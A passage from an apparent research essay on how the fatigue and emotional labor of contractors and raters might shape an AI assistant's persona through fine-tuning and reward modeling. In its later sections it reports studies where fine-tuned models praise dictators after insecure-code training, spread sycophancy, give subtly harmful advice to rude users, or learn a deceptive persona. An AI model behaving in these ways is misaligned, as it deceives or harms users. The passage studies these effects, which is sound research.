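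Surface acting probably contributes to exhaustion, though by less than the raw correlations suggest, because personality could explain some of the link. People who tend toward negative feelings do more surface acting, and they would probably report more exhaustion in any job. But according to Grandey and Gabriel, the link remains when researchers control for such traits, and when they measure acting first and strain later.

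Whether the faking or the exhaustion comes first may not matter much for the text contractors produce, since tired workers would fake more either way. It matters more for any remedy. If the exhaustion comes mainly from low pay and long hours, dropping the display rule from the style guide would leave most of it in place.

The results for deep acting are harder to explain. Researchers had proposed that workers' feelings of authenticity and more pleasant encounters offset the effort it takes. *Why Do Emotional Labor Strategies Differentially Predict Exhaustion?* tested this with three surveys a day for seven days. Deep acting was unrelated to effort, felt authenticity, rewarding encounters or exhaustion. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Grandey remains wary of deep acting and believes that constantly deceiving oneself takes a toll over time.

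The same study is more informative about surface acting, which was associated with exhaustion through the effort it takes and the loss of felt authenticity. Both can occur without a customer present, since a contractor can find it laborious to type that she is so sorry for a stranger's loss and feel false as she does it.

### Whether anyone can tell

Observers often miss faked emotion, which makes the second link harder to defend. Beal, Trougakos and colleagues (2006), in *Episodic Processes in Emotional Labor*, followed 69 instructors at US summer cheerleading camps, each for eight teaching sessions of two to three hours. The company expected constant enthusiasm and could dismiss instructors who broke its conduct rules. Instructors who relied on surface acting controlled their displays effectively from one session to the next, but found the sessions more difficult. They also tended to think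 less of themselves and to have fewer positive emotions in general. Supervisors could judge only the outward display, so a company that relied on their judgments would miss most of these effects.

Groth, Hennig-Thurau and Walsh's 2009 field study, which Grandey and Gabriel summarize, looked at both employees and the customers they served. Customers saw employees who did more deep acting as more committed to good service. Surface acting lowered customers' opinion of an employee only when the customers detected it. Grandey and Gabriel also describe research in which customers' reactions to surface acting, including their tips, depended on how extraverted the employee was.

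Laboratory experiments are even less favorable to the idea that insincerity shows. When researchers tell participants how to handle an emotion, those who suppress its expression change their visible behavior more than those who rethink the situation, which is a form of deep acting. Field studies instead find deep acting more effective. Grandey and Gabriel suggest that the field questionnaires may be responsible, since employees who report a lot of deep acting may be more motivated. The experiments avoid this possible bias because the researcher decides which method each participant uses.

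All these judges could see or hear the person, but readers of a demonstration have only the words, which seem to be a poor guide to sincerity. Beal and colleagues cite evidence that people can't tell authentic stories from inauthentic ones in most situations, although close analysis of individual smiles can separate real from false. A reader who calls a letter of condolence insincere may just be guessing. Since warmth seems hollow when it fits poorly, surface acting could produce hollow warmth only by making the writer less attentive.

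### Scripts and calls

A style guide for demonstrations resembles a call center script, although a script may prescribe exact words. *A Dyadic Model of Customer Orientation* (Brach et al., 2015) found that customers recognized an employee's concern for them partly through authentic displays of emotion. The strength of this effect depended on whether the employee followed a script and on how accurately customers could read such displays. This makes sense, because words chosen by an employer reveal little about the person speaking them. A sympathetic contractor and an indifferent one may write much the same reply if both follow the guide closely.

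Scripts also take away choice, and having a choice seems to protect workers. Grandey and Gabriel report that employees with more autonomy suffered less strain from surface acting. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Grandey has found that faking is stressful when a supervisor constantly monitors it, but she says it can relieve stress when employees choose it to get through an encounter quickly. Contractors have quick encounters, but they are also monitored. Clara and B faced changing rules and accusations of cheating, so even a stock phrase that saved effort could have gotten them in trouble.

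*Emotion Regulation in Customer Service Roles* (2003) had 18 call center employees record their emotions and behavior on pocket computers every two hours for two weeks, producing 537 reports. Grandey and Gabriel say that call center employees faked their emotions more on days when customers were unpleasant, and tried less often to see things from the customer's side. Demonstration writers don't deal with customers, so they lack this trigger for faking.

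Another experiment suggests how a timer could lead writers to replace deep acting with surface acting. Participants took a simulated call from an increasingly hostile customer, then listened to a recording and rated their emotions and acting moment by moment. After the customer turned rude, surface acting rose sharply, while deep acting rose more slowly. Grandey and Gabriel show results for only 19 people, so the exact pattern may not be reliable. But picturing a bereaved man and his brother surely takes longer than typing that grief has no timetable, so a writer with too little time may have to settle for the stock phrase even if they would rather imagine the two men.

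### Fatigue in doctors' notes

The contractor can revise before she submits, so her state can affect a model only if it changes the text she submits. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, looked for such changes in notes that 60 emergency physicians wrote for 129,228 visits to one American hospital between 2010 and 2012.

The researchers compared notes from two kinds of shift. In one, the physician had already worked at least four of the preceding days in a seven-day period. In the other, the physician was working for the first time in seven days. The comparison is fair only if the patients were similar in both groups. Their age, sex and race did not differ noticeably. Of 154 kinds of complaint, 10 were significantly more common in one group, which is close to what chance would produce.

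Hsu and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to guess from a note's wording which kind of shift it came from. They gave it the note's length, its reading level and the share of words in various categories, such as emotion words and pronouns. They also gave it a measure of how predictable the note was. To get this, they further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on notes from the hospital, and calculated how well it could anticipate each note token by token. If p(X) is the probability it gave to a note X with N tokens, the measure is

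perplexity(X) = 2^(−(1/N) log₂ p(X)).

A low value means the note is easy to predict. The value comes from the same log probabilities that developers try to raise during supervised fine-tuning.

Given one note of each kind, neither used in training, the statistical model would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only the patients' complaints did no better than guessing, so the signal came from the writing. The strongest sign was that notes physicians wrote after several days of work were easier to predict. These notes also had fewer words of insight, such as "think" and "believe", more words of certainty, such as "clear" and "never", and fewer uses of "I" and related pronouns.

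These differences are tiny. Predictability had a correlation of about 0.09 with a heavy week, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation among notes. The average note had 328 words, including about five insight words and about one "I" or similar pronoun. A tired physician might leave out one "I think" every few notes. No one could reliably diagnose fatigue from a single note, but a difference this small can be clear across tens of thousands of them.

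A heavy week could affect notes for reasons other than fatigue, so Hsu and colleagues tested the scores against conditions not used to train the statistical model. Scores were higher for patients who arrived between 1 and 6 a.m., when only the overnight physician was taking new cases. They also rose with the number of patients the physician had already seen on the shift, and were higher when the week's shifts had started at irregular hours. Fatigue seems to be the only thing these conditions have in common.

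The scores also had some connection with the quality of care. Among 1,017 patients whom physicians tested for a heart attack, the share of tests that found one was about 18% lower when the physician's note scored one standard deviation higher for fatigue. This estimate is imprecise and only just reaches statistical significance. The number of days worked did not predict the share of positive tests, and Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that their score captures a physician's actual state better than the schedule does.

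The fatigue score seems to measure something broader than tiredness, perhaps how much attention the physician gave to the individual. Notes about Black and Hispanic patients scored higher than notes about white patients, although physicians with heavy weeks treated each group as often as physicians with light weeks did. For Hispanic patients the gap was nearly four times as large as the gap between night and day shifts, and for Black patients it was more than twice as large. Tiredness is unlikely to explain differences that large. Hsu and colleagues use "fatigue" as shorthand for a group of factors that includes reduced engagement, and they suggest that a predictable note may show a physician "viewing the patient in a generic rather than a personalized way".

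Hollow warmth is close to generic writing, in that the same reply could be pasted under another mourner's message. Statistical predictability measures this only roughly, because notes about sprained ankles ought to resemble one another, and a reply could use the brother's estrangement well in very ordinary words.

The shares of positive and negative emotion words in the notes barely changed after a heavy week, apart from a very small rise in anger words. If a tired contractor is similar, she would keep writing the sympathetic phrases her style guide requires but leave out the details that made them fit, and a count of validation phrases would not reveal the problem.

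### Notes from a language model

Hsu and colleagues also had their further-trained GPT-2 write the part of a note that describes the patient's illness, and compared the results with what physicians had written about the same visits. The generated passages got higher fatigue scores. The reported difference is 17% in the abstract of the 2023 version but 74% in the main text. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, an account of the version published in *Nature Communications*, also gives 74%.

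The 2023 paper's detailed results suggest where the larger number comes from. Passages that GPT-2 wrote by sampling, which allows some less likely words, scored 8% above the average for all notes. The physicians' own passages scored 66% below it, a difference of 74 percentage points. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next word, its passages scored 189% above the average. Changing this setting, which the user controls, therefore raised the score by 181 points, more than twice the gap between the sampled passages and the physicians' own, with no change in the training data.

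This result does not show that the model learned to write like tired doctors. Predictability counts for more than any other feature in the fatigue score, and GPT-2 was used both to generate the passages and to measure how predictable they were. Text generated by a model nearly always scores as predictable when the same model is used to measure it, so GPT-2's passages would probably have scored as tired even if rested physicians had written every note in its training data. To find out whether fatigue passes from writers to models, someone would have to train one model on notes from tired physicians and another on notes from rested ones.

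The comparison shows that a language model's text can contain generic sympathy, the main mark of a tired writer, even when no tired writer is responsible. Generic sympathy in an assistant's replies is therefore not enough evidence to blame a contractor's long shift.

### From medical notes to demonstrations

The study of physicians is good evidence that a writer's state can change what she writes, even when she is an expert writing for professional purposes. It supports the second link for fatigue. It is much weaker evidence about emotional labor, because physicians write medical notes to describe patients to colleagues, not to comfort anyone. The study also measured a week's workload rather than burnout.

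Fatigue might show more in a letter of condolence than in a medical note. A physician has to record blood pressure and symptoms however tired she is, and these differ from patient to patient. But many stock phrases of condolence fit any death, so a tired writer can fill a whole reply with them without using anything the bereaved person said. A strict style guide would reduce the effect of fatigue, because it makes all replies more alike, including those by rested writers.

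The absence of a live customer could also make the work easier or harder on the contractor. She can scowl at the timer while she types something gentle, which spares her much of the effort of controlling her expression. But nobody thanks her, and she never learns whether the man made the phone call. Grandey and Gabriel think that feedback from clients and a sense that the work matters may explain why some people are satisfied with emotionally demanding jobs.

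Editing should help a writer hide how she feels. A call center agent can't take back a flat tone, but a writer who notices that a paragraph sounds cold can rewrite it if she has time. Reviewers may catch some of what she misses, particularly factual errors and breaches of the style guide, but they seem less likely to catch a generic reply that follows every rule. Hsu and colleagues suspect that clinicians would be poor at recognizing notes written by someone tired, though they did not test this. When they tested Vicuna-7B, an early open language model, it identified which of two notes had the more tired writer only 53% of the time.

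Some of the most affected writers will also leave. The assistants in Grandey's study who did a lot of surface acting were more likely to want to quit. A contractor who has come to hate writing condolences might stop after a month and so contribute little of the training data. Those who need the money most would be the most likely to stay.

Text-message counselors would be better subjects than physicians for studying this effect. Their work is closer to the contractor's because they write directly to someone in distress, although that person can answer. If one counselor's messages to people with different troubles grew more alike over a long shift and varied again after a few days off, that would be direct evidence that tiredness makes written sympathy more generic. A gradual change over months that days off did not reverse would look more like burnout.

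The contractor may have problems other than tiredness, and these might affect her writing differently. She may be rested but bored. After forty letters of condolence, she reuses phrases that have passed review, though she might write something fresh if the next user wanted help with a dispute over a fence. The physicians' notes can't be used to separate boredom from fatigue, because reduced engagement is part of what the score measures.

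The effects of distress are harder to predict. If her own father died recently, she might use stock phrases to keep the man's message at a distance, or she might write a long, very specific reply that draws partly on her own grief and so could fit him badly. These reactions could cancel out when averaged over many writers, but the effects of tiredness would not.

Surface acting can occur with any of these states or with none of them, and a practiced writer may do it easily while still paying attention to what the man asked for.

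## How demonstrations teach a model a persona

When a developer trains a model on the contractor's reply, the training example contains the man's message and her words, but nothing about the timer, the length of her shift or whether she pictured him holding the phone. At the simplest level, the model could learn a habit of wording, such as offering stock condolences whenever someone mentions a death. It might also infer from the reply what sort of person the assistant is, and then behave like that person in other conversations.

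### The loss and the writer

Developers usually write the goal of supervised fine-tuning as a loss, which is the sum of log probabilities given earlier, averaged over the demonstrations and with its sign reversed so that training lowers it. With N demonstrations, where the i-th pairs a prompt xᵢ with a reply made of tokens yᵢ,₁, yᵢ,₂ and so on, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

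where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The man's message appears only as context, so the model gets no credit for predicting what he wrote.

Nothing in the formula refers to the writer. Even so, a model can lower its loss by keeping track of who is probably writing, because people are consistent. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, point out that inferring a speaker's persona can make the speaker's text easier to predict. If w stands for a kind of writer, the model's prediction can take the form of an average over kinds:

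p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = Σ_w p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, w).

The first factor is the probability, given the text so far, that the writer is of kind w. The second is the probability that such a writer would choose this token next. Once the contractor has typed that grief has no timetable, another stock phrase becomes more likely and a suggested opening for the phone call less likely. A model can make predictions of this form without an explicit list of writers.

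There is some evidence that models infer what kind of writer produced a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarize news articles in the voices of a librarian, a pirate and 20 other characters. When the model read these summaries in its usual role as an assistant, it gave the words low probability at first and higher probability as the voice became clear. When asked whether it had written the summaries, it gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's. G. suggests that the model implicitly compares how well different writers would have predicted the text, but the evidence for this is only correlational. A pirate's voice is also much easier to recognize than a tired contractor's, so the finding may not extend to signs of fatigue in demonstrations.

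### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to training as a whole. In their persona selection model, the characters that a model learned in pretraining are candidates for the assistant, some more probable than others. Each demonstration serves as evidence, raising the probability of characters who would have given that reply and lowering the probability of those who would have answered differently. Several candidates remain after training, so different prompts can still bring out different sides of the assistant. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what a demonstration will teach by asking what sort of person would have answered that way.

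Demonstrations can teach a model a surprising persona. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states.

Marks and colleagues also consider a developer who finds out which emotional expressions users like best and trains for those, so that the assistant always sounds eager to help and never frustrated. If the assistant stays eager while a user abuses it, the model might infer that the assistant is really frustrated and lying about it. The model might even conclude that the assistant is deceptive in general, though the researchers hope this would extend only to white lies. They expect a similar problem if developers train a warm, personable assistant to deny having any emotions, because a person who behaved like that would seem to be hiding them. They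 derive both predictions from the theory, not from an experiment.

The character in this example is a surface actor, who shows eagerness but feels something else. This describes the character as the model represents it, and the worker who wrote the reply may not have been acting. Suppose the eager answer to an abusive user came from a well-paid contractor with plenty of time, who found the insults funny. The text would be the same, so the model would infer the same character. That inference depends on how people who write such replies usually feel, as far as pretraining data can indicate. Those data presumably include many complaints from waiters and call center staff about customers they had to smile at.

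If this is right, a display rule could make an assistant's persona sound false even if every contractor was happy. This is another reason to treat instructions as a rival explanation.

The argument seems weaker for grief than for abuse. Most people would be annoyed by a stream of insults, so an assistant that stays eager throughout looks suspicious. Few would resent a man whose father has just died, and offering condolences to a stranger is ordinary good manners. At worst, a reader would usually infer from a generic condolence letter that the writer wasn't paying much attention. Even for abuse, pretraining data include many descriptions of patient nurses and kind teachers, and a model might take the eager assistant for one of them. The argument alone cannot establish how often a model would infer a hidden emotion, but researchers can look for internal representations of one.

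### A toy calculation

A small example shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model distinguishes only two kinds of writer, those who perform care and those who feel it. A reply contains stock sympathy that ignores a detail with probability 0.30 if the writer performs care and 0.10 if the writer feels it. These numbers are invented. If k of 10 replies are of this sort, and the two kinds of writer were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the writer is performing are

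(0.30/0.10)ᵏ × (0.70/0.90)¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

Each stock reply triples the odds, and each attentive reply lowers them by about 22%.

| Stock replies out of 10 | Odds of performing | Probability of performing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 3 | 4.65 | 82% |

Two more stock replies out of ten change the model's inference from a writer who probably cares to one who probably doesn't. But the result depends on which kinds of writer are possible. Suppose a third kind cares but follows a strict style guide, and so produces stock replies 30% of the time, as the performer does. If all three kinds start out equally likely, 3 stock replies in 10 give the performer and the rule follower a probability of about 45% each. More replies could not separate these two by the rate of stock replies alone. The difference matters only if the two would behave differently elsewhere. For example, a performer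 might flatter users or feign interest in their hobbies, while a rule follower might be frank where the guide doesn't apply.

With the same numbers, a model gains little by telling the two kinds of writer apart. If half the writers perform and half feel, a model that ignores the difference gives stock sympathy a probability of 20%, and its average loss on this feature is about 0.72 bits per reply. Knowing the kind of writer would reduce the loss to about 0.68 bits. Training might not pick up a difference that small unless the two kinds of writer also differed in many other ways.

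### Where training departs from exact updating

Marks and colleagues compare training to Bayesian updating, the procedure used in the toy calculation, but consider a strict version of the comparison too strong. One reason is that someone who updated exactly would learn nothing from reading the same ten replies twice, whereas a second pass through the demonstrations can move a model further toward them. Another is that the toy calculation treats replies as independent, so 30 stock replies out of 100 would put the odds of performing at nearly five million to one. Real replies written under one style guide share a cause, so 100 of them carry much less information than 100 independent ones.

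The order of the evidence also matters in training, though it shouldn't. Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on text that included short first-person reflections expressing the values the researchers wanted the assistant to have. One model's data included these reflections throughout pretraining and another's only near the end, but both models were trained on exactly the same tokens overall. When the finished assistants were tested on moral dilemmas, the one with early exposure ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the one with late exposure ranked learning and creativity highest. Demonstrations come after pretraining, so they may be better at changing an assistant's manner than its deeper priorities.

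How far a persona spreads also depends partly on engineering decisions unrelated to who wrote the demonstrations, such as which layers of the model are trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as home repairs. Once the models had learned the behavior well, less of it carried over when training changed only the last three layers than when it changed only the first three, even at equal rates of unsafe medical advice. The training data contained the same evidence about the writer in both cases.

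### Experiments with narrow training data

Several groups have trained models on one kind of text and tested whether the models' character changed in other contexts. They varied the content of the text or the instructions for producing it, but none compared text written by workers under different conditions. These experiments can therefore show how a model would respond to signs of strain in its training data, but not whether strained workers leave such signs in their writing.

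The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

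The persona selection model explains this well. Someone who slips insecure code to a trusting user may be malicious, but someone who writes it for a security class is just teaching. Nadaf contrasts this kind of explanation with one that involves no inference. On that account, training may make adjustments that help with the narrow task, and some of these may happen to affect unrelated behavior.

Nadaf's own experiments, on a single model with 14 billion parameters, give the inference account mixed support. Nadaf gave the model identical responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern during training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning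 the narrow behavior. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more misalignment, which makes sense if a model treats consistent behavior across subjects as better evidence of character. The security-course comparison did not support the account, since misaligned answers ran at 1.8 to 5.2% after training on insecure code and at 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

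Insecure code is a long way from sympathy. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, is closer, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that it spreads more easily than unsafe advice. They trained models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions and tested them on finance, security and sports. They describe the relation between the rate of a trait in the trained subject and its rate in another subject with the formula

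Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. If α is 0 and β is 1, the two rates are equal, and for sycophancy they nearly were. The relation was regular enough to predict a model left out of the calculation, typically accounting for 94% of the variation in its sycophancy. If hollow warmth behaved the same way, an assistant that had learned stock sympathy from letters of condolence would also use it for divorces and lost jobs.

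The training answers in these experiments displayed the trait openly, but a tired writer's replies would differ only slightly from a rested one's. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on sets of wrong answers to math problems, graded from mildly wrong to nonsensical. The model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong answers, and more than 60% of the time after training on the worst ones. The emergency physicians' notes showed only tiny traces of fatigue, so if such a difference affected a model's character at all, the effect would probably be small too.

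The same researchers ran a second experiment, whose two conditions resemble surface and deep acting. For each of 12 recent events, they prepared two sets of training answers that gave a false outcome. The instructions for the first set were to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The instructions for the second set described a coherent world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers. For 11 of the 12 events, the second set caused less misalignment. Models were generally most misaligned when their internal activity still represented the true outcome as true while they asserted the false one.

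This experiment comes closest to showing that the way a writer approaches a task can affect a model through the text alone. But it is about facts, and the harm seems to come from the trained model's pretense rather than the writer's. "I am so sorry for your loss" may be a similar case. If a model represents AI systems as having no feelings, training it to write this sentence trains it to assert something it represents as false. Any effect would be the same whether or not the contractor meant the words.

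### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers may be able to detect some of these effects before training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait. Researchers start from a description of the trait and generate prompts that bring it out or suppress it. They then subtract the model's average activity in responses without the trait from its average activity in responses with it. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity makes it show the trait. For example, adding the sycophancy vector makes the model start flattering users.

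The researchers screened training data by measuring how strongly each sample activated a vector. They tested this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the samples that activated the sycophancy vector most produced the most sycophantic model, and training on those that activated it least generally had the reverse effect. This held even after another model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. The method also flagged some samples that had looked harmless to people. For example, answers to vague requests made models more likely to invent facts.

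Anthropic also reports experiments with vectors for politeness and apathy. Apathy is fairly close to the detachment of a burned-out worker, so a developer could measure whether demonstrations from the end of a shift activate that vector more than demonstrations from the beginning. This test would be easy to run, and a positive result would be informative. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vectors gave similar readings for their two sets of false answers, even though one set caused more misalignment than the other.

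### A helper who hides a dislike

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people and then tested the assistant in ordinary chats. In one, they used 6,000 stories about a character who gives advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful suggestions in the same friendly tone. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in under 1% of the conversations with rude users.

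Another experiment closely resembles surface acting. The researchers generated dialogues in which one person helps another either with spreadsheets or with a painful event such as a bereavement. They added narration that hinted at the helper's attitude through posture and gesture. In one set of 4,000 stories, the helper's body language implied that he liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. He never said so, and his help was equally good with both tasks.

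The assistant picked up the helper's dislike of emotional support. When choosing between the two tasks, a model trained on stories with neutral narration chose emotional support with probability 57%. The probability was 34% after training on stories in which the helper disliked emotional support, and 84% after stories with the opposite preference. The change extended to choices between tasks that the stories never mentioned, such as logic puzzles and finding comforting films or books.

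So a model can learn a feeling that a character conceals from the person he is helping, and can apply it to the assistant. But the narration revealed the feeling, and the researchers varied the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed. A demonstration contains only what the helper says, with no narration. If a contractor hides her boredom well enough that her reply is as good as any other, the model has no comparable clue to it. Mukherjee and colleagues do cite work in which one model's behavior passed to another through number sequences, but those sequences came from a model, not from a person in a particular mood. The researchers also measured which task the assistant chose, not whether its emotional support got worse.

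Their results also complicate the persona selection model. Stories about other people don't directly indicate what the assistant is like, yet the assistant took on their characters' traits. Some of these traits were pointless quirks that hardly belong to any familiar type of person, such as talking about bees after being told not to do something. The researchers suggest that the model carries a pattern over from the stories to a chat when it represents the two similarly enough internally.

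The assistant was more likely to adopt quirks from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one quirk and dismissive characters another, the assistant showed the first about 50% of the time and the second about 10%. An openly rude contractor might therefore affect the assistant's persona less than a courteous one with a subtle bad habit.

### The roles closest to the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated which characters the default persona resembles. They had three models play 275 roles, recorded each model's average internal activity in each role, and compared it with the activity when the model answered as itself. "Generalist" was among the five closest roles in all three models, and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" were each among the closest in two. "Fool", "zealot" and "narcissist" were among the most distant roles in two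 models, and "pirate" was among the most distant in the third.

The list of roles included caregiver, counselor and healer, but none of these came in the top five for any model. The default persona seems closer to a competent office professional than to someone whose job is comforting people. Lu and colleagues then pushed two models that had only been pretrained in the assistant's direction and had them complete sentences like "My job is to". The models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and friendly or kind personalities. An assistant's professional warmth may therefore come partly from the books and websites used in pretraining, before the model sees any contractor's demonstrations.

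The default persona is also not very stable. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations on several subjects and tracked how closely the models kept to it. The models stayed close during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems. The user's latest message predicted how close a reply was to the default persona much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. The grieving man may therefore get a different persona from someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed. If so, the relatively few demonstrations about loss could matter more for his conversation than the much larger number about code.

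### The character and the person behind it

A demonstration involves two people, the kind assistant portrayed in the reply and the contractor who writes it. A model might learn only about the assistant, just as readers of a detective novel learn about the detective and not about the novelist's working conditions. It might also learn about the contractor. Marks and colleagues allow for both possibilities, since they think a model continuing the story of Linda and David has to represent the implied author as well as the characters. The loss doesn't determine whether the model will associate its assistant persona with the portrayed character or with the contractor.

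This is a good objection to the broader kind of learning. If a model attributes stock condolences to a hurried writer, there is no reason to expect the assistant to become insincere in other conversations. But the objection doesn't apply to plain imitation, because the loss falls whenever the model gives the demonstrated words a higher probability. If some share of the condolence letters are generic, a model that fits them well will write generic letters at about the same rate, whoever it attributes them to.

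Blending is a separate difficulty, since Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers' personas. Habits that many writers share would survive blending, but they would be diluted. Using the invented rates from the toy calculation, if 20% of writers are worn out and produce stock replies 30% of the time, while the rest do so 10% of the time, the overall rate is 14%, only four percentage points higher than if no one were worn out.

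A minority habit could survive better than this if it belonged to a recognizable situation. The 100 stories of sabotage in *Story Imprinting* made up less than 2% of the training set, but the assistant learned the sabotage because the stories all involved an insult. Grief might work the same way if writers cope with sad messages by falling back on stock phrases. The comparison makes the hypothesis look stronger than it should, though, because every insulted adviser in the stories turned to sabotage, whereas some contractors would answer a bereaved man with care. Simple triggered behaviors survived when the researchers mixed their stories with ordinary chats, but in another experiment the effect became much weaker when they mixed the stories with something like pretraining text.

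Human writing may also teach a persona less effectively than text from a model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about villains and domination. This did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but artificial pairs of instructions and responses based on the same content did. Demonstrations are human-written like the web documents, but they have the same format as the artificial pairs. If the format caused the difference, contractors' habits could shape an assistant quite easily. But if the cause was some regularity in model-generated text, human demonstrations would have a weaker effect than most of these experiments suggest.

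## How the state of raters could enter the reward

Raters' strain can affect an assistant through ratings only if it changes which replies they prefer, and does so in a consistent direction, so that the reward model learns to give higher scores to a different kind of sympathy.

### From choices to scores

Developers use the Bradley–Terry model in reverse, to get scores from choices. If raters choose reply y over reply y′ with probability p, the score difference that reproduces their choices is the logarithm of the odds:

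r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 60% of raters prefer one reply to another, for example, its reward should be 0.41 higher. The developer trains the reward model to lower a loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the reply the rater chose and y_l is the one she rejected.

This loss has no variable for the rater. If a rater would choose one letter on Monday morning and the other on Friday night, the reward model can only learn something in between. Researchers usually assume that raters share a stable preference and that their disagreements are random error around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk drop this assumption and let the score depend on the rater's state s, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y | s). The choices then reflect an average over the raters' states. If nearly all the raters were in much the same state, this reduces to the usual model.

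### From a small shift to different replies

In their simplest case, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing y by an amount d. If unstrained raters choose y with probability p₀, the average is

(1 − f) p₀ + f (p₀ + d) = p₀ + f d.

Suppose reply y is full of reassurance and reply y′ suggests an opening sentence for the grieving man's phone call. Rested raters are evenly split between them. If f is 0.20 and d is 0.15, the average shifts by 0.03, so raters choose the reassuring reply 53% of the time. A reward model that fitted this pair exactly would score the reassuring reply higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, whereas with only rested raters it would score the two equally.

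Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the difference. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y before this stage, and λ the strength of the penalty that keeps it close to that starting point. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that gives each reply with probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising one reply's lead by Δr therefore multiplies its odds against the other by exp(Δr/λ). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not give a value for λ. If it were 0.1, a lead of 0.12 would multiply the odds by about 3.3, and a model that had written the two replies equally often would now write the reassuring one 77% of the time.

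| Strained share f | Shift d | Average shift | Added reward gap | Odds multiplier, λ = 0.1 | Odds multiplier, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 3.32 | 1.13 |

The researchers chose the values of f and d in the lower two rows to illustrate the mechanism. Their paper contains no data from raters. The top row shows how small the effect would be if strain shifted choices by only two percentage points.

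A low penalty magnifies every difference in reward, including differences that come from good judgment. Suppose rested raters chose the practical reply 60% of the time, and strain cut this to 57%. With λ at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write either reply would write the practical one 94% of the time after training, instead of 98%. Strain could therefore change an assistant's behavior most where raters would otherwise be nearly indifferent, as they may well be between two kind letters that differ only in how closely they fit the reader.

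The reward model also has to learn what the winning replies have in common. It scores many pairs with one set of parameters, so an advantage of 0.12 on a single pair would be indistinguishable from its errors. But if strained raters kept favoring replies that open with validation, the model could learn to reward that opening. The equation for π* also describes an ideal optimum, which actual training only approaches.

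### Why more labels do not remove a shared shift

A few tired raters among thousands make little difference if their mistakes are random. If raters flip a share s of their choices at random, a preference probability p becomes p(1 − 2s) + s. With 10% of choices flipped, 80% falls to 74%, but 50% stays at 50%. As long as fewer than half the choices are flipped, random error narrows the gap between scores without changing which reply is ahead, and a larger sample makes the remaining gap easier to detect.

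When strain pushes most raters the same way, it shifts their average judgment, even if they don't influence each other. A reply that should win 49% of the time can end up winning 52%, and collecting a million more labels under the same conditions would not correct this.

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a style guide may also resemble each other in their choices, which makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the design effect, a standard correction in survey statistics. If raters work in clusters of n people, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same cluster, the design effect is

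D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

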